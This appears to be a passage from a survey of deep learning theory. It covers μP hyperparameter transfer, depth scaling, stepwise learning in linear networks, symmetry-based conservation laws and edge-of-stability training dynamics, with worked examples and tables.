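This is the clearest completed case in deep learning theory of one theory absorbing others. With the right exponents, the framework yields both older limits, though the mean-field equation also requires letting the steps become infinitely small. The framework also shows that, at infinite width, the NTK description fails for every scaling with r = 0. The kernel theory goes wrong more because of the scaling it assumes than because real networks are finite, since an infinitely wide network with another scaling can learn features.

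The absorption is limited, however. Theorists have a formula for test error in kernel limits but none of similar generality for feature-learning limits, whose equations are difficult to solve, so kernel theory remains the better tool within its own range. Factors other than width can also make training lazy. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce from work by Lénaïc Chizat and others, a network of only 200 neurons was rich when its output was multiplied by 0.1 and lazy when the multiplier was 30. The classification also assumes that training starts from random weights, so it doesn't explain why fine-tuning a pretrained model is sometimes nearly linear.

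### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The framework's main new prediction is that good hyperparameters for a wide network can be found by tuning a narrow one. Suppose we want to multiply a sum of n random numbers by a constant c so that the result has a typical size of 1. The best c is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000. If we write c = α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases, so we can find it with the smaller sum. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues argued that μP does the same for neural networks: it factors out the correct powers of width, and the best remaining constants should then be nearly the same for narrow and wide models.

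They first showed that ordinary practice lacks this property. When they widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer under the standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. Under μP it stayed almost constant. They then applied the method to transformers, the architecture behind current language models:

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Loss with published settings | Loss with transferred settings |
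|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million parameters | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million parameters | 2.03 | 1.98 |

Tuning for BERT-large took about as much computation as training that model once, and the same search also provided settings for a smaller BERT model. For GPT-3, tuning took 7 per cent of the computation used for training. Without μP, copying settings to BERT from the small model used for tuning made training diverge.

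The GPT-3 comparison was not fully controlled. The baseline mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the new model used higher numerical precision because it was unstable at the original precision. In a smaller but better-controlled translation experiment, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model both directly and by transfer from a 4-million-parameter model. They gave both methods the same computing budget and repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning.

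Learning rates, learning-rate schedules and initial weight sizes transferred across width, but settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, did not. The best values of those settings depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

### Simpler routes to the same rule

A critic can object that deriving μP takes much less theory than this. In a linear network with output V·U, where U and V are vectors of n weights, the entries of U are typically about 1 in size under the standard scaling. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V, where θ depends on the error. The output then contains the term θU·U, which is about 10,000θ at a width of 10,000. Dividing V's learning rate by n reduces the term to about θ at every width. A similar calculation for U gives the rest of the μP rule for this network.

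*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, but notes that a toy model is enough to rederive it. A commenter on the post objects that μP only keeps activations at a stable size. Similarly, *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers who normalised layer outputs and learning rates on empirical grounds obtained transfer across width consistent with μP.

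Stable activations alone do not determine μP, because the NTK scaling keeps them stable too. The short calculation recovers μP once it also requires every layer's features to change by an amount that does not shrink with width. The Tensor Programs framework adds a proof that no third kind of limit exists within the family, and a way to calculate the limits. Successful transfer is therefore good evidence for the scaling argument but weak evidence for the rest of the framework, which other results, such as the Word2Vec calculation, test more directly.

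### Why transfer works, and when it does not

Neither the short calculation nor the full framework explains why transfer is useful. If a small model behaved exactly like an infinitely wide one, its best learning rate would transfer perfectly, but nobody would need the large model. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing much at a smaller width than the loss does. Yang, Hu and colleagues observed that it does, but did not explain why.

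Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, first proved that the best learning rate under μP converges to a positive constant as the width grows. The proof applies to networks without nonlinearities, trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate, and every term beyond the linear one vanishes as the width grows, so the loss becomes a parabola. For a single example with normalised inputs, the best learning rate in the limit is 1/L, where L is the number of trained layers. At finite width n, the best rate differs from its limit by at most about n^(−1/2). Under the standard scaling, the best rate falls to zero as the width grows. Hayou also proved convergence for any fixed number of steps, provided that the limiting loss has a single minimum, but did not give a rate of convergence for this case.

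Convergence can still be too slow to help. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) compared the gap between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width with the extra loss from using the best hyperparameters for width n in an infinitely wide model. Transfer is fast if the extra loss shrinks more quickly than the gap as n grows. They proved that transfer eventually makes better use of computation than tuning the large model directly if and only if it is fast.

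Ghosh and colleagues found that transferring hyperparameters from narrow networks to wide ones helps in some tasks but not in others. In a regression model with random, untrained hidden features, making the model ten times wider reduces the loss gap about tenfold and the extra loss from transfer about a hundredfold, so transfer helps in choosing the ridge penalty. But when a μP network had to decide whether points in 64 dimensions lay inside a ball, the best learning rate kept drifting as the width increased, and transfer had no clear advantage. They suspect this is because a network with one hidden layer needs an enormous number of neurons to represent the ball accurately. In another synthetic task, the best rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so experiments on narrower networks would have been misleading.

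Results were more favourable for language models. Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on Wikipedia text with Adam, and the learning rate tuned at a width of 128 was almost optimal at 2,048. To find out why, they split each update into the directions that reduced the loss most and the rest. The top 60 directions in each layer accounted for most of the improvement and behaved almost identically at every width. The remaining directions reduced the loss more as width increased but were less sensitive to the learning rate. This would explain how the best learning rate can stop changing with width while the loss keeps falling, although Ghosh and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative.

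The explanation also depends on the optimiser. Muon, a newer method, spreads each update more evenly over the directions of a weight matrix. With Muon, the improvement was less concentrated in a few directions, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 was noticeably worse for the widest models than their best rate.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also matters in long training runs. The usual version multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength. For a model 16 times as wide, μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate under Adam by 16, which unintentionally weakens the decay by the same factor. An "independent" version avoids this by multiplying the weights by 1 − λ. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), Kosson and colleagues trained language models with up to 1 billion parameters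 and found that learning rates transferred well only with the independent version. They conclude that independent weight decay is a central mechanism of transfer in practice. If so, the width limit explains only part of μP's success.

### Very deep networks

Depth raises a similar question of scaling. Transformers are residual networks: each block of layers adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. With L blocks, one can write

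h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + L^(−α) F(h(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the vector that enters block ℓ and F is the block's function. For 100 blocks, each contribution is multiplied by 0.01 if α = 1 and by 0.1 if α = ½. The first choice keeps the total under control even if all the contributions point the same way. The second does so if they point in random directions, because a sum of 100 random steps is only about ten times as long as one step. As the depth grows without bound, the stream changes smoothly from block to block when α = 1, but follows a kind of random walk when α = ½.

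In 2023, Yang and colleagues argued that α = ½ works best in practice and that no value allows true transfer across depth. Dey and colleagues tested this claim on transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initial weight size stayed stable only with α = 1. When they trained models of up to 1.9 billion parameters on compute-efficient amounts of data, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate, but α = 1 still gave the best results. At the largest size, it needed 11.8 per cent less computation than μP without depth scaling, and 34.4 per cent less for a model with 179 layers.

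Dey and colleagues explain the difference with a stricter definition of feature learning, under which a layer's representation should depend nonlinearly on the parameters of that layer and all earlier ones, even in the limit. With α = ½, each block becomes nearly linear in its own parameters as the network gets deeper, so part of the network is lazy even though its features change. Simon and colleagues, however, consider it unsettled which depth limit is more important.

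### The Discretisation Hypothesis

All this work matters for practical networks only if they resemble their infinite counterparts. Simon and colleagues use the name Discretisation Hypothesis for the belief that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. A network would then be like a computer simulation of the weather, which divides continuous air into a grid. A finer grid takes more computation and brings the result closer to the solution of the continuous equations. A network's width and depth would correspond to the fineness of the grid.

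On this view, finite size generally makes a network perform worse, and its advantage is that it saves data, time, memory and computation. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that cannot be obtained in any other way would falsify the hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

The finding by Vyas and colleagues that a moderate width works best counts against the NTK limit but does not falsify the hypothesis. Their networks approached that limit, and the advantage at moderate width came at least partly from learning features. Under μP, a network can keep that advantage at infinite width.

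Under μP, the evidence mostly favours the hypothesis. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained four-layer GPT-3-style transformers at widths from 256 to 32,768 with the same hyperparameters. Wider models matched or outperformed narrower ones throughout training, except for one brief period, although the researchers ran each width only once. Practical models may still be far from the limit. In the Wikipedia experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the remaining gap in loss shrank with width n roughly as n^(−0.52), so halving it would take nearly four times the width.

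The ball task also shows that a network can be very wide by practical standards and still approximate its infinite-width limit poorly. Yang and Hu's theorems also keep the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, but practical models are trained on far more examples than they have neurons per layer. An infinitely large model can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so this kind of limit cannot show how loss depends on model size when data are plentiful. Some theorists therefore let the model and the dataset grow together.

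### Feature learning as a finite-width correction

In their 2022 book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin start from the kernel limit and calculate corrections for finite width. The first correction allows the kernel to change during training. Its size depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is 0.01 for a fully connected network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons. In this approach, feature learning disappears as the network gets wider, whereas in μP it remains in the infinite-width limit.

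These accounts are compatible because they compare a given network with different wider networks. One can choose the constants so that the standard scaling and μP agree exactly at a width of, say, 1,000. The network at that width then belongs to both families, and only the wider networks differ. In practice, the more useful limit is the one close enough to the network that a few small corrections are enough.

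For networks that learn features strongly, the kernel limit seems a worse starting point than the feature-learning limit, since related higher-order terms did not fix the kernel description in experiments by Vyas and colleagues. Other theorists, including Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan in 2023, have calculated finite-width corrections to the feature-learning limit. These corrections describe how a finite network fluctuates around a limit in which the features already change.

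## Solvable linear networks, stepwise learning and symmetry

The equations for feature learning in wide networks are hard to solve, but they become much easier if the network contains no nonlinear functions. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. It can represent only what a single matrix can, so it would do badly on most practical tasks. But its output depends on products of weights, which makes its training nonlinear, and its loss can have the same long plateaus and sudden drops as an ordinary network's. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for the whole course of this training.

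### A separate learning curve for each component

Suppose a network has two weight matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and trains on squared error with very small steps. The data affect training only through two matrices: Σxx, which holds the correlations among the inputs, and Σyx, which holds the correlations between outputs and inputs. The weights follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

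where the time constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Saxe and colleagues assumed *whitened* inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that Σxx is the identity matrix. They then split Σyx into components by singular value decomposition:

Σyx = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each component links a pattern of inputs, rᵢ, to a pattern of outputs, qᵢ, with strength sᵢ. If the outputs are properties of living things, a strong component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

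Their other main assumption was an *aligned* initialisation, in which each component has its own direction in the hidden layer. The components then train independently. If a and b are the sizes of one component's weights in the first and second layers,

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

When a and b start equal they stay equal, and the learned strength u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

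This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow again at the end because u is close to s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ)]

Here u₀ is the starting value. The component reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Suppose two components have strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The first reaches half strength after about 1.3 time constants and the second after about 3.5.

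| Time constants | Share learned, strength 3 | Share learned, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

If the network had only one weight matrix, both components would reach half strength at the same time, after 0.69 time constants. The network therefore learns them in order because it has two layers. Each layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights, so a component grows exponentially at first, at a rate set by its strength.

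Smaller initial weights make the steps more distinct. From a start of one millionth, the two components reach half strength after 2.5 and 6.9 time constants, but each rise takes as long as before. During a plateau the weights lie near a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions, like (0, 0) in the network with two weights. Every stationary point of a linear network's loss is either a saddle or a global minimum, so descent can't get stuck in poor local minima. This largely explains why training succeeds in this simple model.

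With D weight matrices of equal size, the equation becomes τ du/dt = D u^(2−2/D)(s − u). At a strength of 0.001, a component grows about seven times more slowly with three matrices than with two. But depth doesn't have to slow training if the strengths start close to 1. Saxe and colleagues found that they do when the initial weights are random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. When they trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, learning time grew with depth if the networks started with standard random weights, but not if they started with orthogonal ones.

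### How much depends on the assumptions

Small random weights soon align by themselves, because the strongest component grows fastest and comes to dominate, so an engineer doesn't need to know the components in advance. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, calculated how far it gets ahead. If the initial weights have size ε, then by the time the strongest component's weights reach a size of about 1, the rest have a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.001 and strengths s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, this is 0.01. A theorem in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, in the limit of vanishing initial weights, the network learns the components one at a time, each at a time proportional to 1/(2s), where s is the component's strength, and between these times its output is the sum of the components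 learned so far.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the noise from training on small random batches does not fundamentally change the steps, and their experiments agreed qualitatively even without an aligned start. The order of learning, however, depends on the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters around which the loss stays low, can amplify weaker features before stronger ones, according to *Minor First, Major Last* (2026).

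The assumption of linearity matters most. Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a network whose neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, on a synthetic tree-structured task. The curves were similar, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the task. A tanh network is nearly linear while its weights are small, so they expected the formula to work early in training and fail later.

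### Stepwise learning in nonlinear networks

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extended the stepwise account to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They distinguish three regimes by the size of the initial weights. Very large weights lead to the kernel regime, moderate ones to the mean-field or μP regime, and very small ones to stepwise learning. In the last case, every neuron is at first dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Their method approximates training by repeating two stages:

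1. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction in which its output correlates with the remaining error, and slowly grows. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active.
2. The active neurons jointly reduce the loss until it stops falling, which changes the remaining error for the neurons that are still dormant.

The loss plateaus during the first stage and drops during the second. Kunin and colleagues can use these rules to calculate the order, timing and size of the drops. In a linear network, the method selects the strongest remaining component, as in the 2013 solution, and it also handles inputs that are not whitened. The extension to such inputs remains a conjecture, though simulations support it. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the method matches gradient descent in the limit of small weights covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own pair of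 weights.

Kunin and colleagues' main nonlinear example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves of particular frequencies, but had not fully explained how these waves emerge. The method predicts that a network whose neurons square their inputs learns the waves in order of their magnitude in the encoding of the numbers, from largest to smallest. Kunin and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 20, with an encoding made of three waves of magnitude 10, 5 and 2.5. According to their formula, the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0. A network with 18 neurons learned the waves in the predicted order, and its training closely followed the calculated course.

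Zhang and colleagues cover more architectures, but their predictions are less precise. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best solution. Adding a second neuron with zero weights leaves the function unchanged and the gradient of the loss at zero, so the narrow network's solution is usually a saddle for the wider one. Two neurons with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a while and gain one effective unit at each step.

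On this account, a function is simple if it needs few effective units. That means a low-rank matrix in a linear network, few kinks in a network of ReLU neurons (which replace negative values with zero), and few attention heads in a transformer. Zhang and colleagues proved that the saddles and the paths between them exist, but their argument that training follows these paths is partly heuristic. They also found that similar steps in two loss curves can have different causes. The steps arise in linear networks because the components of the data differ in strength, and in networks that are quadratic in their first-layer weights because some neurons grow faster than others from their random initial values.

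Results for deep nonlinear networks mostly concern the first step. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activation functions. The answer depends on r, the number of early layers whose initial weights have a small size ε, rather than on the total depth:

| Layers with small weights | Length of plateau is proportional to | Effect of reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 |
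|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | almost none |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | about 2 times as long |
| 3 | 1/ε | about 10 times as long |
| 4 | 1/ε² | about 100 times as long |

Deep linear networks follow the same laws if all their layers start small. For each value of r, Rawal and DeWeese fixed one constant from a single measurement on MNIST, then accurately predicted the plateau's length for other initial sizes and for CIFAR-10. They also found that in networks with a single output, all the features of the target leave the first saddle together instead of one at a time. Linear theory gives a reason to expect this, because Σyx then has only one row and so only one component.

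*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best direction of escape from a deep ReLU network's first saddle is close to low rank in the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, the largest singular value is at least twice any other. For some targets with no linear correlation with the input, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives the order of learning in a two-layer network from the eigenvalues of a single matrix, the average of y xxᵀ. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls it an open problem to prove that learning is stepwise throughout training, especially in deeper networks. Kunin and colleagues note that practical loss curves often show no visible steps, although a smooth curve may be the sum of many small ones.

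### From a conserved quantity to a symmetry

Under the equations for a and b, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so a² − b² stays constant. This explains why the starting point determined the final weights in the two-weight network. When the weights start at (0.1, 2), w₂² − w₁² stays at 3.99. The only pair of positive weights with this difference and a product of 3 is (1.27, 2.37).

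Saxe and colleagues traced this law to a symmetry. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves their product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In physics, Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem connects continuous symmetries like this one with conserved quantities such as energy and momentum.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, turned the observation into a general method that also works for nonlinear networks. If some continuous change of the parameters does not affect the loss, the gradient has no component in the direction of that change. Gradient descent with tiny steps moves only along the gradient, so it never moves in that direction. They applied this argument to three kinds of symmetry:

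| Change that leaves the loss the same | Where it occurs | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the same number to a set of weights | Before a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | The sum of the weights |
| Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number | Batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's input | The sum of their squares |
| Multiplying incoming weights by a positive number and dividing outgoing weights by it | ReLU and linear neurons | The difference between the two sums of squares |

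Other researchers had already noticed several of these laws separately. The symmetry argument derives them all in the same way and also shows when they fail. The laws are exact only for infinitely small steps. With batch normalisation, for example, each step is at right angles to the weight vector and so lengthens it. A step of length 0.1 takes a vector of length 1 to about 1.005. The 2020 study derived formulas for this drift that include finite steps, momentum and weight decay. In the image network VGG-16, trained on 200 classes of photographs, individual weights moved erratically, but the combinations of weights identified by the symmetries followed the formulas. For two-layer linear networks, *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) shows that the drift is at most on the order of the square of the learning rate.

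The laws also fail when the activation function lacks the required symmetry. Rawal and DeWeese showed that the drift for an activation function σ depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the neuron's input. This expression is zero for linear and ReLU neurons. For tanh at z = 0.1, it is less than 1 per cent of the neuron's output, so the linear law holds approximately while activations are small.

This is the second case, after μP, of a broader theory fully absorbing a narrower one. The law for linear networks follows from the broader theory as a special case, the theory explains where the law fails, and experiments on VGG-16 confirmed new predictions. However, the parallel with Noether's theorem in physics is inexact. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every conservation law comes from a symmetry, at least locally, but that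 some symmetries produce no law. A symmetry yields a conserved quantity only if its direction of change is everywhere the gradient of some function. For example, a linear network with two 2 × 2 matrices has four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities, because the fourth symmetry is a rotation, whose directions circulate and so cannot be a gradient.

Nguyen and Montúfar also derived the complete set of conservation laws for the attention layers in transformers. In a language model trained with finite steps, the conserved quantities could stay nearly constant while the loss fell, but some drifted during long training.

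The symmetry framework accounts for the conservation laws but not the learning curves. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) point out in *Noether* that symmetry restricts the path of training without fully specifying it. In the linear example, a² − b² stays constant, which confines the weights to a curve. The data determine where on the curve the weights stop and how quickly they get there.

### Symmetry as a general explanation

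Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*. They propose that networks break and restore symmetries of their parameters during training, and that this is the main cause of three hierarchies: the successive stages of training, the match between a network's complexity and its task's complexity, and the progression from detailed to abstract representations across layers.

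Their mechanism depends on symmetric states, in which a symmetry leaves the parameters unchanged. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer never affects the output, and if the neurons have identical weights, the swap does not change the parameters either. Gradient descent cannot separate two identical neurons, so they act as one and the network has fewer effective parameters. If their weights differ slightly, training can amplify the difference and break the symmetry, which makes the network more complex. Near a symmetric state, the output has no linear dependence on the symmetry-breaking directions, so the neural tangent kernel cannot describe this process.

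Weight decay has the opposite effect. Suppose a component of strength s in a linear network has weights a and b and loss ½(s − ab)², and weight decay adds ½γ(a² + b²). The best learned strength, ab, is then s − γ if s is greater than γ, and zero otherwise. With γ = 1.5, a component of strength 3 settles at 1.5, while the weights of a component of strength 1 return to a = b = 0, the state that stays the same when both change sign. The number of surviving components therefore adapts to the task. Ziyin and colleagues think that noise from small batches has a similar effect, because it is weaker in symmetric states and noisy systems tend to drift towards regions with less noise. They acknowledge that this argument still lacks a formal treatment.

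In one experiment, a small network starting from very small weights learned to imitate another network. The loss dropped at about the times when pairs of neurons became distinct. This is weak evidence that symmetry breaking causes the steps, because almost any theory of stepwise learning would predict the same timing, given that identical neurons cannot represent different features.

Their experiment with ResNet18, a standard image network, is more informative because it removes the symmetries. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network showed neural collapse, in which images of the same class end up with nearly identical representations. Without the symmetries, representations within each class still differed substantially. This suggests that symmetry is necessary for neural collapse in that setting, though not for abstract representations in general.

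In other experiments, Ziyin and colleagues widened a network with two hidden layers and found that the rank of its representations stopped growing if training included weight decay or small-batch noise. Two vision transformers, with 80 million and 300 million parameters, had similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers. Both results fit the proposal, but neither isolates symmetry as the cause. Ziyin and colleagues also trained two deep linear networks on differently transformed versions of MNIST and found that every layer of one network had the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation. Their theorem explains this result but does not cover nonlinear networks.

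Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry alone is not enough, since most of their examples also need weight decay or noise. They also accept that some of the phenomena can occur without symmetry, and that symmetry may result from a more fundamental principle, perhaps from topology. Singular learning theory offers another explanation for sudden changes in complexity, treating them as phase transitions.

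The proposal also does not explain the order or timing of learning. The components of strength 3 and 1 in the linear example have exactly the same symmetry, so symmetry cannot explain why the network learns one after 1.3 time constants and the other after 3.5; the difference comes from the data. The 2013 solution gives these times, and alternating gradient flows predict similar times for some nonlinear networks. To include either theory, the symmetry proposal would have to predict the same times from the symmetries and the data together.

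## The edge of stability and the effective path of training

Most of the results so far assume gradient flow, in which the steps are so small that the parameters follow a smooth path down the loss. With practical learning rates, the parameters often jump from side to side across a steep valley of the loss, and gradient flow then gives the wrong path. A corrected smooth path, called the central flow, predicts the course of training well when every step uses the whole dataset.

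### The stability limit

Suppose a network has one parameter x and the loss is ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηa) x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a curvature below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of error after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
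|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | −0.98 | 0.13 |
| 101 | −1.02 | 7.2 |
| 110 | −1.2 | 83 million |

At a curvature of 101, the error flips sign and grows by 2 per cent at every step.

With many parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The largest eigenvalue is called the *sharpness*. On a quadratic loss, the parameters evolve independently along each eigenvector, so training diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Classical optimisation theory guarantees that the loss falls at every step as long as the sharpness stays below 2/η, and many engineers used this as a guide to choosing the learning rate.

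### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during full-batch training, in which every step uses all the training data. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Its sharpness rose steadily, which they called progressive sharpening. The learning rate was 0.01, so the limit was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters oscillated along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as expected from the quadratic case, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

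But training did not diverge. The loss began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it across a wide range of architectures and tasks. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured much of this in 2020, but their experiments used small batches, where the pattern is less clear.

The learning rate limits the sharpness. When the researchers reduced it from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new limit. A small enough learning rate avoids the edge altogether but makes training much longer, in one comparison 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. When a VGG image network was trained with tiny steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so staying under the limit throughout would require a learning rate below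 0.0009.

The kernel theory does not account for this behaviour. In the NTK limit the Hessian barely changes, so there is no progressive sharpening. Consistent with this, wider networks sharpened less in the 2021 experiments.

### How oscillation lowers the curvature

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot show why training recovers. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the explanation in the third derivative of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. A toy loss with two parameters has the necessary features:

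L(x, y) = ½(100 + y)x² − y

This is a valley with its floor at x = 0. The curvature across the valley is 100 + y, and the loss along the floor falls as y increases, so the way down leads into a narrower part of the valley. With a learning rate of 0.02, gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = −(1 + 0.02y) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.02(1 − ½x²)

Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, training goes through four stages:

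1. While x is small, y grows by about 0.02 per step, and the curvature rises above 100.
2. Because the curvature is over the limit, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. The x² term pushes y downwards. This push has the same direction on both sides of the valley, so it does not cancel when x changes sign. Once the size of x exceeds √2, the push outweighs the slope of the valley floor. The curvature peaks at about 102, after some 120 steps, and then falls.
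4. The oscillation keeps growing, to nearly 4, until the curvature drops below 100. Then x shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

In a real network, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction. Damian and colleagues write α for the rate at which the ordinary gradient raises the sharpness and β for the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The sharpness begins to fall when |x| exceeds √(2α/β). In the toy loss, both constants are 1. The equations are equivalent to a predator-prey model, with the oscillation as the predator and the excess sharpness as the prey.

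Meanwhile, gradient descent continues to reduce the loss in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions they checked on standard networks, that gradient descent stays close to a path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof covers only the case where a single direction is at the limit, and it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

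A simple argument also gives the value 2/η without assuming anything about the third derivative. A gradient step of length s changes the loss by exactly s²(h/2 − 1/η), where h is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the sum of these changes cannot decrease without limit. If the steps do not shrink and the loss does not grow without limit, the average of h must therefore approach 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) bases its account of the edge on a running total of this kind.

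### The central flow

In practice, several directions often reach the limit together, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped following individual oscillations and calculated only their average effect. Suppose the parameters are at w + xu, where w is the smoothed position, u is the sharpest direction and x oscillates around zero. The part of the gradient proportional to x averages out, but the part proportional to x² does not. If σ² is the average of x² and S is the sharpness, the smoothed path follows

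dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The last term is a penalty on sharpness. Its strength, σ², is the only unknown, and the researchers determined it by requiring that the sharpness not rise past 2/η. When the ordinary gradient would push the sharpness above that limit, the penalty must exactly cancel the push, so σ² = 2α/β. In the toy example, this gives σ² = 2. The actual x² ranges from 0.01 to about 15 over a cycle, but it must average 2 for the curvature to return to its starting value.

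When the sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. When several directions are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and similar requirements determine it uniquely.

Equivalently, the central flow follows the gradient but removes any part that would raise the sharpness past 2/η. The learning rate therefore sets both the speed of training and the ceiling on sharpness. The loss never rises along the central flow. The measured loss is higher and more erratic because the actual parameters lie on the walls of the valley rather than near its floor. The average difference should be σ²/η, which is 100 in the toy example.

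Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. They ran each optimiser and its central flow from the same starting weights. The central flow generally stayed close to the optimiser, while gradient flow moved far away from it. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillations, even when a vision transformer's weights were oscillating in three directions at once. This is a demanding test because the theory has no free parameters to fit to the measured oscillations.

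They derived similar flows for RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's step size to the size of recent gradients, and for a simpler version with one shared step size. For RMSProp, the sharpness penalty sped up training. When they removed it from the flow, the parameters entered sharper regions, where the optimiser takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly.

The predictions become less accurate at larger learning rates, in networks with ReLU neurons, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modelling. Computing the flow takes so much computation that the tests used only small networks. Cohen and colleagues expect similar results at larger scale, because other researchers have observed the edge of stability on much larger datasets.

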